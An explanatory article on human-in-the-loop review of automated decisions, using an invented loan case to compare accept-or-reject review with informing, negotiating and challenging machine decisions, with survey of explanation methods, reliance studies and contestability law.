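# Human-in-the-loop modes of interaction with AI: challenging, negotiating and informing machine decisions

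## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop of a machine decision?

"Human in the loop" describes arrangements in which a computer system makes or prepares a decision and a person takes part while the system is running. Banks use them to assess loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and public agencies to handle benefit claims. The term now also covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The person in the loop is then usually the agent's user, who approves consequential actions before the agent takes them. In most cases, the person can only accept or reject the machine's output, though in principle she could also challenge the decision, negotiate it with the system, or inform the system of something it lacked.

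The phrase "in the loop" is loose, partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists aviation, where a person guards against unintended harm, autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions, and machine learning, where people's responses become training material. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that using the phrase indiscriminately hides what the person does and what results from it, and helps writers to present a system favourably. The objection seems fair when the phrase is used without explanation. Writers would find it harder to present a system too favourably if they had to set out, step by step, how the decision is made and what would happen without the person.

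### From application to decision

An automated decision about a person typically has four steps: the system takes in facts about the case, a model turns them into a score, a rule compares the score with a threshold, and an action follows. For example, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, text from 2007), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes how credit card lenders add up points for items such as income, length of employment and time at the current address. The bank grants credit to applicants who score at or above a cut-off and refuses those below it. Some banks also have staff review applications within a certain range of scores before the bank responds.

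The following loan application is invented. The bank's cut-off is 50, and a higher score means a safer borrower.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Base | 55 |
| Income | +6 |
| Short credit history | −7 |
| Two recorded missed payments | −8 |
| Score | 46 |

The applicant scores four points below the cut-off, so the rule produces a refusal. Because the score is close, the bank sends the file to a member of staff and waits for her decision before replying.

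Quite different things went into the refusal, so "the computer refused him" describes it poorly. Some of them are supposed facts. According to the FDIC manual, a wrong entry in a credit report makes the score wrong too, by an amount that depends on the entry's weight. Such errors can occur without anyone lying or making a clerical mistake. If a lender has not reported a card's credit limit, a scoring model may use the highest balance ever drawn instead, which makes the borrower look closer to his limit than he is.

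The score also contains a limited forecast, since most credit scores only rank people by risk. A bank that wants to read a probability off the score needs it to be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. In the manual's example, an industry chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank is seeing 5 in 20. The score may still rank people correctly, but the chart's probability is much too low.

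Finally, the cut-off is a business policy. A bank that lowers it makes more loans and accepts more losses. The same applicant, with the same file and score, gets his loan at a bank with a cut-off of 45.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and she can step in from outside to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. One can tell whether a person is in the loop by asking if the decisions would stop without her, since if they would continue, she is at most on it.

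In the invented case, she is in the loop because the refusal letter can't go out until she signs it off. She would still be in the loop if signing off became routine, as long as the process required it. Suppose the bank changed one setting, so that the letter went out at five o'clock unless she stopped it. Her screen might look much the same, but she would now be on the loop, and if she were ill, that day's refusals would all go out unread. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role in the two arrangements differs in kind, and the example of the sick day suggests they are right. An older scale of levels of automation places the two arrangements at adjacent levels, treating the second as only slightly more automatic.

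People on the loop can act at different times. A reviewer works in real time if she watches refusals as they come up and can halt one before it takes effect. If she instead audits last month's refusals, she can change how the system treats later applicants, but the earlier letters have already gone out. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives an example of this periodic review, in which tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. A person can also act beforehand, by setting limits on what the system may do and revising them with experience. Baum and Laux expect this advance form to matter a good deal for AI agents, which may act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to correct each action.

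"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a particular process, so both can apply to the same person. In one example, a driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car can't make without the driver's confirmation, and on the loop for routes around traffic, which the car picks itself but the driver may override.

The distinction is also easiest to abuse here, because somebody has to decide what "the process" is. A bank's reviewer plays no part in producing a credit score but is indispensable to answering the applicant, so a bank that wants to advertise a human in the loop can truthfully claim one by defining the process as answering the applicant. Being in the loop does not amount to oversight, either. On Baum and Laux's account, an overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the system and to intervene to reduce its risks. A person who clicks "approve" on everything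 does not meet this standard, which bears on what the law requires of human review.

### The reviewer and the decision subject

Two people have a stake in the invented loan, and discussions of "the human" tend not to distinguish them. The reviewer has the authority to confirm, change or stop the machine's decision. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the applicant. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) makes much the same distinction between decision makers and decision subjects, and points out that the relation between the two varies. A doctor who reviews an AI recommendation has a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Someone who processes loan applications has a weaker duty of that kind, or none, and works for the organisation that profits from the system.

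They also differ in what they know. The applicant knows whether he missed those two payments, but only the reviewer, who sees just the record, has power over the outcome. An explanation that suits one may be of little use to the other, and Mansi and colleagues note that companies have much more reason to build explanations for the people who operate their systems than for the people affected by the decisions.

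In hospitals, more than one person often reviews a machine's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights suspected bleeding on head scans and gives the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan with the tool's help and decides on treatment, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift. With an AI agent, one person can hold several roles. For example, a user who approves a payment from her own account both reviews the decision and bears the cost of a mistake.

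### Kinds of explanation

Reviewers and decision subjects may receive an explanation of why the system gave its output. Four kinds of explanation are common.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. In the common additive form, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) sets out, a base value plus the shares of all the inputs gives the model's output, or approximately so:

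output ≈ base + share of input 1 + share of input 2 + …

For the loan, the equation is 55 + 6 − 7 − 8 = 46. It is exact because the invented scorecard is just a sum. For a complicated model, the shares come from a simpler model that stands in for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) stresses that shares are also relative to a chosen baseline, and a different baseline gives different shares for the same prediction. A share is also not, in general, a causal effect. Deleting the missed payments from this scorecard adds exactly 8 points, but in a model whose inputs interact, deleting an input with a share of −8 could change the output by a different amount.

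A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that turned down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. They define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that gives the other result with everything else held constant, but add that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the nearest one alone. The invented applicant has at least two. He would have scored 54 with no missed payments on file, and 50 with an income worth 10 points instead of 6. He might be able to act on the first by disputing the record, and on the second by finding a better-paid job.

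Similar examples are the past cases in the model's training data closest to the present one. A loan officer might see three earlier applicants with comparable files and how their loans turned out. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, caution that people may misunderstand why the cases are similar. A person shown two red, round objects may assume that colour mattered when the model relied on shape.

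A written rationale explains a decision in ordinary prose, which language models produce easily. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that it can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its output. If the rationale for the loan read "refused because of recent payment problems", it would be fluent and partly true, but it would omit the short credit history, which took off 7 of the 15 points he lost. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a given input. Faithfulness matters legally in US consumer credit, where a lender that turns someone down must give its principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual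 basis of the decision.

### Overreliance and underreliance

A reviewer can err by following the machine when it is wrong, which is overreliance, or by not following it when it is right, which is underreliance. She overrelies if she confirms the refusal at 46 when it is a mistake, and underrelies if she grants the loan when the refusal is sound.

The definitions cover only the machine's output and the final decision, and leave out the reviewer's initial judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) shows why this matters. If a reviewer reads the file before seeing any score, she may wrongly decide to refuse. The score then also recommends refusal, and she confirms her decision. This usually counts as overreliance, yet the machine may have had no influence on her. A stricter approach described in the paper classifies only cases where the person and the machine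 initially disagree, because only then can an observer see whether she gave way and whether she should have. This requires a record of her first judgement. A review screen that opens with the score and the recommended refusal leaves no such record, so the bank cannot later tell whether she deferred to the machine or happened to agree with it.

Calling a decision wrong also requires a standard. The refusal could be wrong because the missed payments never happened, which someone can check. It could also be wrong because this applicant would have repaid, which the bank will never find out if it refuses him.

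### What the reviewer can do with a 46

The reviewer in the invented case works under accept-or-reject review. She sees the machine's output and can only adopt it, in which case the bank refuses the loan, or set it aside, in which case the bank grants it. This gives her real power over the outcome. According to the FDIC manual, staff who override a cut-off bring in information that the score did not take into account. A letter in the file about a new permanent job, which the scorecard has no line for, could properly persuade her to approve the loan.

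Now suppose she suspects that the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. Neither button lets her send the entry back for checking, or rerun the score without it and see the resulting 54. She can only refuse the loan because of a record she doubts, or grant it on a hunch. If she grants it, the entry stays on file, and the applicant's next request will lose the same 8 points.

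Or suppose she accepts every fact in the file but thinks 7 points is too harsh a deduction for a twenty-two-year-old's short credit history. She can override again, but without a recorded reason, the bank's figures would count this override the same way as one made because of a mistaken record. The people who maintain the scorecard could not tell from the count whether to correct the data or the weights. The FDIC manual treats a large volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off, and as a threat to the bank's ability to judge whether its scoring works.

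A feature attribution on her screen would help her see where the points went, but it would not let her act on any line of it. The applicant, who could say at once whether he had missed the payments, hears nothing until the letter arrives.

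## What can a person do besides accept or reject?

Accept-or-reject review left out three actions that could have helped in the invented loan case: informing, negotiating and challenging. A person informs a system by giving it facts, corrections or rules that change this decision or later ones. A person negotiates with a system by exchanging views with it over one or more rounds, in which either side may revise its position. A person challenges a decision by disputing it or its grounds and requiring an answer or a reconsideration. Researchers who study how people decide with AI have seldom built systems that allow any of the three.

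### Seven patterns in 105 studies

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 studies, from 2013 to June 2023, in which people made complete decisions with the help of an AI system on a screen. The review broke the interactions into steps such as "predict", "request", "modify" and "decide", and recorded who took each step and in what order. Some studies tried several arrangements, so this produced 131 sequences, most of which fit one or more of seven patterns. The loan examples of these patterns below are invented.

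| Pattern | Loan version | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The reviewer sees the file and the score of 46 together, then decides | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | She records her own decision, sees the 46, and may revise | 28 |
| Request-driven assistance | She must ask for the score or its explanation | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | She sees an estimate of the applicant's job security, but no score | 16 |
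| User-guided adjustment | She removes the missed payments and sees the score become 54 | 9 |
| Delegation | She hands the file to the system, or the system hands it to her | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The system prompts her for details one by one, then gives a score | 6 |

The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. About half of the sequences were AI-first, which is accept-or-reject review or close to it. In 81% of those, the system added something to its answer, such as an explanation or a confidence value. Researchers have evidently put much more work into what the person sees than into what she can send back.

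The rarer patterns also let people do less than their names suggest. In five of the nine sequences with user-guided adjustment, people could change an input only to explore how the output changed, for example by editing a defendant's details and seeing the new predicted risk of reoffending. The other four collected feedback to improve the model later, which did not affect the case at hand. In most of the dialogues, people supplied constraints until the system could propose a solution, which is more like filling in a form than negotiating. One study of delegation comes closest to allowing a challenge, because the user could object to the system's allocation of cases and take a decision back. However, that objection is about who decides, not what the decision should be. The scheme covers only the AI and the user who decides, so it leaves out people such as a loan applicant who disputes a refusal.

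Gomez and colleagues found three instances of user-guided adjustment in healthcare and none in finance and business, the field that includes the loan case. These figures come from experiments, and banks or hospitals may use a different mix of patterns. Experimenters have their own reasons to prefer the simple ones. AI-first assistance makes it easy to show how adding AI changes a task, and AI-follow assistance lets them record a person's judgement before the advice can affect it.

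The count is also getting old, since it stops in mid-2023, before most research on assistants built on large language models. These models make it much easier to build systems that exchange ordinary prose with people, so a count made today would probably find more dialogue. Newer reviews measure other things. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a review of collaboration patterns by You and Li, but that review covers only healthcare. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) looks at whether people and systems adjust to each other. Of the works it covers, only seven involve mutual adjustment and only eleven followed people through more than one episode. So even if chatting with a machine is common, two-way exchange still seems scarce in research.

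### A grammar of messages

A designer who wants to add a missing move needs a smaller unit than a whole pattern. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024), in *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, treat every interaction as a series of messages between a person and a model. A message has a sender, a receiver and one of two primitives, "provide" or "request". Its content belongs to one of three types:

- Input is what goes into the model, such as the applicant's file.
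- Output is what comes out, such as a score or a decision.
- Feedback is additional information from either side, such as a rating, a validation or an explanation.

A message can also refer to other items. A request for an output that refers to an input is an ordinary query: here is the file, what is the score? Under accept-or-reject review, the reviewer's click provides feedback that refers to an output. In the same notation, the three richer moves could look like this for the loan:

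| Mode | Sender and receiver | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Applicant to reviewer | `request(new decision: output, [file: input, refusal: output])` | The applicant asks for a fresh decision on his file |
| Negotiate | Reviewer to system | `provide(score 50: output, [file: input, score 46: output])` | The reviewer proposes deducting 3 points for the short credit history, not 7 |
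| Inform | Reviewer to system | `provide(missed payments 0: input, missed payments 2: input)` | The reviewer replaces a wrong entry with a right one |

The reviewer who informs the system changes the input, and the scorecard then calculates a result of 54. Negotiating instead means accepting the file as it stands and disputing the result.

But the proposal of 50 counts as negotiation only if the system can reply with a position of its own, perhaps a score of 48 and a reason for deducting 5 points. If the system cannot reply, the same message is an override. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust similarly describe a user sending a corrected prediction in two different exchanges. In one, the model has given its prediction and the user contests it, so the designer may need a rule for whose answer prevails. In the other, the model has requested a correction, perhaps because it was uncertain, and the user's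 answer should have more influence on later training.

The grammar records what passes between the parties but not what the receiver must do in response. Older languages for communication between software agents try to define how a message affects the agent that receives it, but Tsiakas and Murray-Rust deliberately leave that out. The omission does little harm in screen design, but it matters a great deal for a challenge, because the grammar represents a request that somebody has to answer in the same way as one that everybody may ignore.

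### Oversight, deferral and collaboration

*Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, by Punzi, Setzu and colleagues, sorts systems in which people and machines both contribute to decisions into three paradigms, which make it easier to see who has authority. Under human oversight, the machine does the task while a person monitors it and accepts or rejects the output. "Socratic" machines withhold their answer when their confidence is too low or when a person would probably do better. In human-AI collaboration, information and corrections pass in both directions.

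A Socratic version of the loan system might decide every application scoring below 40 or above 60 and leave the rest to the reviewer. She would decide the application that scored 46 herself, with no recommendation. More elaborate versions also learn from records of an expert's past judgements, so they can give that expert the cases she tends to get right. Researchers call this learning to defer.

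This gives the reviewer more power, but only over the cases she receives. Punzi and colleagues point out that in current designs only the machine can hand over a case, and the person has to accept its answers in the cases it keeps. The machine also takes no feedback from her during the decision. Suppose another applicant scores 38 because two missed payments on his file belong to a stranger. His application would never reach her. A wrong record can lead a system to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and deferral based on confidence does not protect against such errors.

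The collaborative systems that Punzi and colleagues describe mostly let people inform a model. In one approach, the model presents a decision with its explanation and prompts the user to correct both, so the user can change the importance of an input as well as the label. Other systems show the rules behind a decision for the user to confirm or edit, sometimes without retraining the model. Punzi and colleagues consider it an open question which form of two-way communication works best. They prefer systems that help a person weigh all the plausible options, an idea they take from the computer scientist Tim Miller.

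### Evidence in place of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you the right answer, whether confident or not, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative you propose, and never gives an answer of her own. Miller argues that most decision support, including the explainable kind, behaves like Bluster, and he proposes "Evaluative AI", which would behave like Prudence.

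His example is the diagnosis of a skin lesion. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses that it rates as likely, without choosing among them. The clinician selects one, say basal cell carcinoma, and the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, is scarred and sometimes bleeds, and has a typical colour) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). She can go through the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding. In the loan case, the reviewer might hypothesise that the applicant will repay. The tool would list his income as evidence for this, and the short credit history and missed payments as evidence against it.

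Miller's main argument is that a person who sees a recommendation tends to fixate on it and look for reasons to believe it, and that a typical explanation supplies such reasons. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on an early idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If this holds more widely, a tool should let people form hunches and make those hunches easy to test.

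He limits the proposal to decisions with medium or high stakes that come up rarely enough for an accountable person to explore the options. A bank handling thousands of small loans a day would be unlikely to qualify. He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but argues that Evaluative AI gives them more control and follows the way they already reason. When he described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but that is weak evidence of what people would use at work. In earlier experiments he cites, participants least liked the designs that best stopped them from following wrong advice.

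The evidence for and against a hypothesis needs a measure. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the "weight of evidence", which compares how likely a fact is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = log [ P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 5% of borrowers who repay have two missed payments on file, compared with 20% of those who default. The weight of the missed payments for "will repay" is then ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. If the facts are independent of each other given the hypothesis, a person can add up their weights. Le and colleagues also allow a person to multiply each weight by how important she judges it to be. A clinician who knows that dense hair on a skin image is irrelevant can set its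 importance to zero, which changes her total but not the model.

### Three tests of Evaluative AI

In the first controlled comparison, Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of twelve houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence. The Evaluative AI group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

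| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score averages the squared gap between the probability a person states and the actual outcome, so confident mistakes worsen it most. The Evaluative AI group had the best score and took no longer than the others. Le and colleagues report the second row as overreliance and the third as underreliance. Two of the groups never saw a prediction, so "agreement" describes their behaviour better than "reliance".

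The model was wrong about half of the houses, so a design that made people agree with it less often had an advantage. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence on every option cut agreement by about 21 percentage points where the model was wrong and by about 7 where it was right. If those rates held for a model that was right more than about three times in four, the design would lose more right answers than it could gain.

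Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all of it favoured a medium price and much of it counted against a high one. In a follow-up where participants explained their choices in writing, they all chose medium, but the right answer was high. A tool that withholds its recommendation can still lead everyone to the same mistake, because the evidence comes from the same model as the recommendation.

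*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from Evaluative AI. In the study, 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, given 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. The model was right in 15 of 20 cases. People in the Evaluative AI group could press one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people working alone and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that Evaluative AI made estimates worse. People using it took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the recommendation group.

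Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round, which is the problem Miller anticipated. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. When Kornowicz asked participants afterwards how they had decided, those working alone mentioned three characteristics on average, while those in the Evaluative AI group mentioned fewer than two, so control over the evidence evidently did not lead them to think through more of the case.

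The newest test measures how people decide as well as how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but the amount of evidence people needed before they answered yes did. Recommendations lowered this threshold, and recommendations with explanations lowered it most. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds shifted too.

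Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it is less clear whether it does harm. On their scale, zero means no leaning towards yes or no, and people working alone scored 1.16, which is very cautious about saying yes. A recommendation moved them about 0.2 closer to neutral. That would be bad in a police investigation, where a hasty yes may accuse an innocent person, and possibly good in screening for a disease. For a bank, it depends on whether a yes means that the applicant will repay or that he will default.

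All three experiments used members of the public doing short tasks for small payments, whereas Miller had accountable experts in mind. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) provides some evidence on how experts behave. In that study, clinicians thought aloud while using several kinds of AI information. They used this information to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall state, and form and evaluate treatment plans, although some resisted having it in the process at all. So experts can use a machine for more than a second opinion. Evaluative AI has not been shown to improve their decisions, however, and the results with lay people give no strong reason to expect a large gain.

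### Challenge, negotiation and informing compared

Prudence never states a view, so she never changes her mind. A reviewer who uses Evaluative AI can question her own hypothesis as often as she likes, but she needs a different kind of system to correct the file or have a weight in the model revised.

| Mode | Who starts | What is exchanged | What can change | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
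| Accept or reject | The system, with an output | A verdict on the output | This decision | The reviewer |
| Challenge | Usually the decision subject, sometimes a reviewer | An objection with its grounds, then an answer | This decision, and the rule or model if the objection exposes a general fault | A person with authority to reconsider |
| Negotiate | The reviewer or the system | Positions and reasons, over one or more rounds | This decision, including the system's own recommendation; the model usually stays as it is | Usually the reviewer |
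| Inform | The reviewer, the decision subject, or the system by asking | Facts, corrections or rules | This decision if the system recalculates it, and the model or rule if the correction is stored | Whoever decides how the new information counts |

Nobody seems to have grouped challenging, negotiating and informing together, and the literatures on them developed separately. Work on challenging decisions comes mainly from research on contestability, meaning whether a decision system is open and responsive to dispute. Negotiation belongs to research on deliberative AI, in which a person and a model discuss a case. Informing draws on interactive machine learning and on explanations that people can edit. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust come closest to combining the three. They discuss requests to modify a decision, negotiation, and controls for giving a system feedback, but they treat all of these as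 parts of contesting a decision. In their example of negotiation, a human controller revises a decision after hearing from the person it affects, so the negotiation is largely between two people.

Informing a decision should be kept distinct from challenging it because only a challenge creates a duty to respond. If a loan applicant informs the bank that the missed payments are not his, the bank may do nothing with that information. If he challenges the refusal on the same ground, someone owes him an answer. Letting him enter more data on the bank's website would not create that duty.

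People can also inform a model without overseeing its decisions. Wilson and colleagues note that the loops in which people's feedback improves a model were not designed to provide oversight. For example, a reviewer's corrections to a hundred files this month might improve next year's scorecard without changing any of this month's refusals.

One case can call for all three modes. The applicant challenges the refusal, which obliges the bank to look again. The reviewer confirms that the missed payments belong to someone else and informs the system, and the score rises to 54. If the entry had been correct, informing the system would not have helped, and the reviewer would have had to negotiate over the 7 points for a short credit history. The bank would have needed to decide beforehand whether its own reviewer could change a score with a good argument.

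## How can a person challenge a machine decision?

A challenge obliges somebody to answer, but it does little for a person who cannot find out what to object to. A school district in Houston, Texas, evaluated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that predicts pupils' academic growth, and ended some teachers' contracts because of the results. The company behind EVAAS would not release its code or method, which it regarded as trade secrets. In 2017, twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated the right to due process, because the teachers had too little information to challenge the terminations meaningfully.

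Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, see the case as a reason to borrow from administrative law, which holds government departments to account. Government decision-making, like that of algorithms, is often hidden from outsiders, and governments have spent a long time working out how outsiders can dispute the results. Their example is Australia, which has refined its system over about 40 years.

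### From notice to remedy

A person first needs to be told that there is a decision and that he may dispute it. Good practice in Australia is to warn people before a decision goes against them, so that they can respond. In the invented loan case, the bank would write to the applicant while his score of 46 was still provisional and list the two missed payments. He would reply that the payments were not his, and the bank might never send the refusal. This is probably the easiest point to catch a wrong record.

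The applicant then needs grounds, meaning a claim about what is wrong with the decision. Someone with standing to appeal an Australian government decision can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A bank letter that reads "your credit score was too low" contains almost none of this. The applicant can't tell from it that the bank has confused him with somebody else.

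In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review of a decision from the stronger evidence that should overturn it. A serious possibility of error is enough for a review. A credit applicant might show this by stating that he never had an account with the lender that reported the missed payments. A letter from that lender naming the real account holder would be enough to overturn the decision. If the bank demands the letter before it will open a file, the applicant has to finish the investigation himself, although the bank can trace the entry more easily.

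Somebody with the authority to change the decision must then reconsider it. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by an algorithm would produce the same decision. In this case it would, because the same file gives the same 46. In Australia, the agency that made the decision usually reviews it first, and an outside body may do so afterwards. A merits review looks at the facts, law and policy to determine whether the decision was right. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, and can order the original decision-maker to decide again if it was not. The applicant needs a merits review, because the bank may have followed its procedure correctly but used another man's record.

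If he wins, the bank deletes the missed payments, the score becomes 54 and he gets the loan. Whether he wins or loses, the bank should tell him the outcome and the reasons for it, because he may want to take the matter further. A full remedy would also correct the entry at its source, so that other lenders do not refuse him too.

People agree less on how to build all this for machine decisions. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government, mainly from companies and academics, about a proposed set of ethical principles for AI. Most respondents wanted the procedures that already exist for human decisions, and several insisted on a human reviewer. National Australia Bank warned that a person who remakes a contested decision may introduce bias and reach results that nobody can reproduce. None of the submissions described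 in detail how someone would lodge a challenge. KPMG's Future AI Forum objected that victims should not be solely responsible for finding mistakes. This seems right, because every step described so far depends on the applicant knowing that something is wrong and having time to pursue it.

### Facts, inferences, rules and machines

The applicant could object to the refusal on quite different grounds, and they call for different evidence.

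| Dispute over | The applicant's objection | What would support it | What changes if he wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The missed payments are not mine | A letter from the lender that reported them | His score becomes 54 and the bank approves the loan |
| An inference | My short credit history does not make me a bad risk | A permanent job, or years of rent paid on time | The bank approves the loan despite the 46 |
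| A rule | Seven points is too much to deduct from any young borrower | Repayment records for many young borrowers | The scorecard, for everyone |
| The use of a machine | A person should decide this | A law or bank policy that gives him that choice | Who decides |

Disputes over facts are the easiest to settle because both sides can usually agree on what would prove the point. In a dispute over an inference, the applicant accepts the record but rejects what the bank infers from it, so they have to argue about probabilities.

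*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) gives an example in which an objection to one case becomes an objection to a rule. A lender's system classes people as continuously employed only if they have a job and have taken no career breaks, and it refuses everyone else. An applicant who was refused because she took parental leave can only offer an excuse if all she learns is that her career break counted against her. Seeing the rule lets her object that it makes no allowance for parental leave, and the lender can then add an exception for all applicants.

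However, individuals are badly placed to dispute most rules. The young applicant knows how he pays his own bills, but not how thousands of other borrowers with short histories have behaved. Some of the Australian submissions therefore proposed class actions, and others wanted independent oversight and audits. Lyons and colleagues point out that an ombudsman can find systematic faults that may be invisible in any single case. Without such measures, a bank could reverse every decision that was successfully appealed and still keep using the scorecard that produced them.

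In a dispute over the use of a machine, unlike the other kinds, the applicant doesn't need to show a mistake. He could accept that the scorecard is accurate and still want a person to hear him. Whether he can insist on a human hearing depends mainly on the law.

### Can an explanation prove that a decision was wrong?

Researchers often justify explanations of AI by saying that they help people to contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, test this claim by first defining what a wrong decision is. For a loan, they distinguish three decisions about the same person:

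- The normatively correct decision matches the truth, so the bank lends if he would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is the one that accurate facts about him justify, so the bank lends if P(repays | true facts) > τ, where τ is a threshold the bank has chosen.
- The actual decision uses the bank's own model and records, so the bank lends if the model's estimate of P(repays | recorded facts) > τ.

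A bank can have good evidence for refusing a loan and the decision can still turn out badly. Someone with every sign of being a bad risk might win the lottery and repay the loan, but the bank could not have known that. An applicant has a much stronger complaint if the bank's model or records led it to a decision that the accurate facts did not justify.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common kinds of explanation do not establish that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a man's application and gives him a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved him with £10 more in annual income. He may reasonably reply that two such similar people should receive the same decision. If he is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might be the approval, and his refusal could still be correct. A sharp difference between similar applicants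 can also be justified, as when one is 17 and the other is 18.

Feature attributions give even weaker grounds for a challenge. Suppose that LIME, a popular method that approximates the model around each case with a simpler one, shows the chance of approval rising with the size of the loan requested. This looks absurd and may mean that some of the model's probabilities are wrong, but they could be wrong without changing any decisions. The lender could also reply, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) explains, that the person is challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model itself.

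Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals in cases of discrimination. In one of their examples, Kenji, a rejected job applicant, would have been hired with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The second statement gives him grounds for a challenge even if the first describes a smaller change. This does not contradict what Freiesleben and colleagues prove, because they set ethical objections aside. Kenji only has to show that the decision depended on something the employer had no right to consider, not that he would have done the job well. A counterfactual can therefore show that a decision broke a rule about how to decide, but it rarely shows that a prediction was wrong.

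Kenji still has to obtain the right counterfactual. Many are true of any one refusal, and an employer that expects a dispute has good reason to give the one about the extra year of experience. Asking for all of them would be impractical. Huang and Grote note that a system might give the same answer if only an applicant's race or only his sex were different, but a different answer if both were, so someone who wants to rule out discrimination must test the combinations. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2^k − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three attributes and 1,023 for ten.

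Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They would limit the number of questions because unlimited questioning could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The proposal shifts some power to the applicant, but case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

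A person can challenge a simple mistake without any of this. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The man whose file contains a stranger's missed payments would likewise benefit more from a printout of that file than from any explanation of the model.

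### Evidence that should change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal by the bank's own standards. The most straightforward is a wrong entry whose correction changes the outcome, as it does when the score rises from 46 to 54. The bank can hardly call the new score unreliable, since it uses the same scorecard for everyone else. To find such errors, people would need to see their data and try corrected values in the model.

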